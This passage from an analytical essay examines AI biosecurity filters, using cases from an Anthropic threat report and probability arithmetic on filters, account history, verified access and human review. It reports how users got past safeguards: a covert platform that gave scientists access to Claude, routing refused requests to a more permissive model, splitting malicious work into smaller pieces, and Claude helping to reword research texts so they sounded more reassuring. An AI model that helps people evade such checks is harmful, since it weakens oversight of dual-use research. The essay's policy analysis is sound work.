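| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a pandemic strain, or the creation of one | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant proposal on immune evasion in the virus family that includes smallpox | Weakening a virus, or strengthening one | Let it through |
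| Atlas of venom peptides, with software to optimise them | Painkillers and antidepressants, or incapacitating agents | Let most of it through |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly therapies, or toxic agents | Let most of it through |

The filter flagged the chikungunya proposal in May 2026. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic says it investigated because of the combination of subject and institution, even though the filter had already blocked the requests. Its investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. The research continued after the block, and Claude later helped edit texts that described the research in more reassuring terms. Anthropic doesn't say whether the filter let those texts through because of that wording.

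The smallpox-family proposal, which Claude Opus 5 drafted in full in about an hour, is the clearest example of the limit on what a filter can decide. The proposal's stated aim was to find out which viral genes disable an immune defence, and it focused on weakening the virus. The same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to strengthen one. Even a filter that analysed the biology perfectly could not have determined what the findings were for.

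The filter let most of the toxin work through by design. Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that no one can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields, so that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm." This is true of requests like the smallpox-family proposal but too broad for filters in general, since a filter can judge most clinical and educational questions without knowing the sender's intent.

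Even asking the researchers about their purpose might not reveal it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so their honest answers would have been wrong.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. It describes most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential, but does not say how many fall into the second group. Because the search covered only activity linked to these institutions, it does not show how common such work is among other users.

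Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who warns against treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. He says the pathogens circulate naturally and threaten public health now, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. He would judge a project by the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and any other evidence of a national weapons programme. The researchers may have evaded access controls to keep their work secret, but they could also be ordinary scientists who wanted the best tools available.

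Koblentz could be right about the evidence and Anthropic could still be right to block. Suppose one in 10,000 people who would send such a proposal works for a weapons programme, and a military affiliation is 20 times as common among those senders as among the others. Learning that a sender has a military affiliation then raises the chance that they work for a weapons programme to about one in 500. The sender is still almost certainly not working on a weapon, but a one-in-500 chance would justify a block if the possible harm from a weapon were more than about 500 times the harm of blocking a legitimate scientist. Outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was in the actual cases, because Anthropic has withheld most of the identifying details.

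### Account history

A series of requests may reveal more about a person's purpose than any one of them does. Suppose a person with a harmful purpose is twice as likely as anyone else to send each of ten requests. If the requests were independent, receiving all ten from one person would multiply the odds that the purpose is harmful by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A probability of one in 10,000 would rise to about 9%.

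Questions from the same account usually aren't independent evidence of purpose. A toxicologist who asks one question about toxins will ask many more, so ten such questions show what the person works on but not why. An account's history is more useful when it contains behaviour that is rare among honest specialists, such as hiding the nature of a project.

In a surveillance malware case from the same threat report, Anthropic says Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user divided the work into smaller pieces. A filter that scores each piece alone may find nothing harmful. The report doesn't measure how many such projects a review of account history would catch, or how many innocent accounts the review would flag.

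For cyber misuse, Anthropic has developed a score called ARiES that covers a person's activity across several of its products. It combines the threat the person poses, how much the model contributes to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Up to 35 points depend on the threat, which includes clear intent, attempts to evade detection and technical sophistication. A similar score for biology would need to treat technical sophistication differently, because virology professors would otherwise get extra points for their expertise.

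Combining many requests also makes a biased filter more likely to single out the wrong accounts. If the filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests from clinical users and 0.5% of those from other users, a clinic that sends 1,000 harmless requests will collect about 100 false flags, while another organisation that sends as many will collect about five. A rule that investigates any account with more than 50 flags would pick out the clinic nearly every time. Anthropic uses a similar threshold in its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, and takes action when an organisation's prompts reach a certain rate of violations. Such a threshold is fair to a hospital only if staff confirm the violations or compare the hospital with similar institutions.

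The main objection to reviewing past conversations is privacy, because a company has to keep them, and they may contain a hospital's patient details or a drug company's unpublished results. Anthropic argues that detecting misuse requires some data retention, and notes that the chikungunya platform used a service that retained no data. But researchers have reason to worry, because Anthropic's report also says that scientists inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, citing the toxin researcher's progress reports, and Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with governments and other AI companies. A provider could reduce the exposure by keeping only flagged conversations or deleting everything after a few weeks, but either would leave less evidence of projects that develop slowly.

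### Verified access for professionals

A provider can also check people before they ask anything and then apply a looser filter to those who pass. Suppose one in 10,000 people interested in a dual-use topic has a harmful purpose, and a check admits half of the legitimate users but only 1% of the harmful ones. The chance of a harmful purpose falls to about one in 500,000 among those who pass and rises to about one in 5,000 among everyone else. If blocking is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds one in 100,000, a provider with no check would have to block everyone, but one that uses the check can serve half of the legitimate users.

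Anthropic has exempted some users from its filters since at least May 2025, when it described manual checks on an organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policies and information security. Anthropic says its current Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Access to the most capable models has come more slowly. In late August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, for using Mythos-class models in life-science research. With the release of Fable 5.1, it said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

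Anthropic is offering scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, but these do not loosen the filters, and biologists and chemists who take them are still limited to Opus-class models.

OpenAI has separate arrangements for its general models and its specialised one. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the general models and is open only to organisations. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe research that fits the institution's mission. The terms call for controls against misuse by insiders, a named person responsible for those controls, and notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. Organisations other than some government bodies must also cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone uses the access in breach of the terms.

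The specialised model is GPT‑Rosalind. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only qualified US enterprise customers could use it when it launched in April, but eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply since 11 September. They must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure systems.

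These checks produce evidence that a stranger can't easily copy into a prompt. They are less useful against users like those in Anthropic's five cases, who were working scientists. The bird flu researcher had a credible institution, and a check of credentials alone might well have admitted all of them. Verification is much better at telling professionals from novices than at telling one government laboratory from another. An account may also represent more than one person, as in the smallpox-family case, where one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. OpenAI's requirements for approved users and regular access reviews address that problem if the institution enforces them.

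The calculation itself leads to unequal access. People who don't pass the check look riskier as a group than they did before it, although nearly all of them are harmless. They may include independent researchers, patients' families and small hospitals that can't accept open-ended liability or appoint someone to monitor insiders. Anthropic's free places require a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, at an academic or nonprofit institution. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", but it limits that programme to select institutions with service agreements.

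The companies have partly addressed this problem. An investigator verified by Anthropic can add the other members of their laboratory. OpenAI's list of permitted uses includes clinical work and supervised education. Anthropic said that projects under a grant programme for rare diseases might be eligible for exemptions if they were likely to trigger its biology filter. Each option requires an institution or a formal project, so none helps a parent who wants to understand a child's diagnosis. A filter that recognises ordinary medical questions would be a better remedy for that parent.

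Neither Anthropic's August announcement nor OpenAI's application terms report how many applicants fail, how long approval takes or how often the looser filters still block approved users. Without these figures, no one can tell how much lost research the programmes recover. OpenAI makes a related case for access in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, arguing that frontier AI should give an advantage to those who prevent and detect biological threats. A filter that blocks defenders as often as attackers gives the advantage to attackers if they can use another model.

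### Human review

In the opening example, the filter flags 10,039 requests per million, of which only 40 are harmful. Reviewing each flagged request for five minutes would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time person. Suppose the reviewers confirmed 90% of the harmful requests and correctly dismissed 99% of the harmless ones. They would be left with 36 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, a precision of about 26%. That is much higher than the filter's 0.4%, but still too low to justify automatic bans.

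The reviewers could be that accurate only where the text contained enough information or they had other evidence. If two texts are identical, neither a person nor a filter can tell their purposes apart from the text alone. Human review helped in the chikungunya case because the investigators could look at the institution, the accounts and the platform behind them. A second text filter adds none of that evidence, and most combinations of filters in Karne's tests did no better than the best single filter.

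Review also takes longer than a doctor with a patient can wait. It suits applications for access, appeals against repeated blocks and investigations of suspicious accounts better than live conversations. Reviewers of clinical conversations may see confidential patient information, so a hospital might prefer its own staff to examine flagged conversations first.

The chikungunya case also shows the limits of what a provider can do after a review. Anthropic banned the accounts in May and worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, but the operator regained access within days.

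### Restricting whole topics

If a filter can't separate harmful from harmless requests on a topic, the provider can block the whole topic without judging anyone's purpose. That decision depends on the average chance of harm across the topic. Suppose one in 100 requests about a certain laboratory technique has a harmful purpose, and the technique accounts for 1% of requests in a field that is otherwise harmless. Then one in 10,000 requests across the field has a harmful purpose. If the filter can reliably recognise the technique, blocking the whole field would prevent no more harm than blocking the technique alone, and it would wrongly block about 100 times as many requests.

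Developers therefore restrict whole topics partly because a filter cannot tell apart identical texts with different purposes, and partly because they lack a better filter. Fable 5's launch restriction was mostly due to the lack of a better filter, since the August update removed most of the biology blocks in Anthropic's tests without opening the fields that the company still considers too dangerous.

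The two virus cases affected by the filter give some evidence of what happens when it stops people. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but could use only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies, much less than its stronger models would have given. The developers of the chikungunya platform instead arranged to use another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Restriction reduced the help in the first case, but in the second it may only have led the developers to get help from another model. Both assessments come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work.

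The restriction hinders people who develop vaccines, antidotes and drugs, because their work is concentrated in the restricted fields. They can use Anthropic's Opus models in the meantime, so how much research they lose depends partly on how long the restriction lasts. A provider can spare most professionals that loss by opening verified access before it restricts a topic, but Anthropic restricted the topic first with Fable 5.
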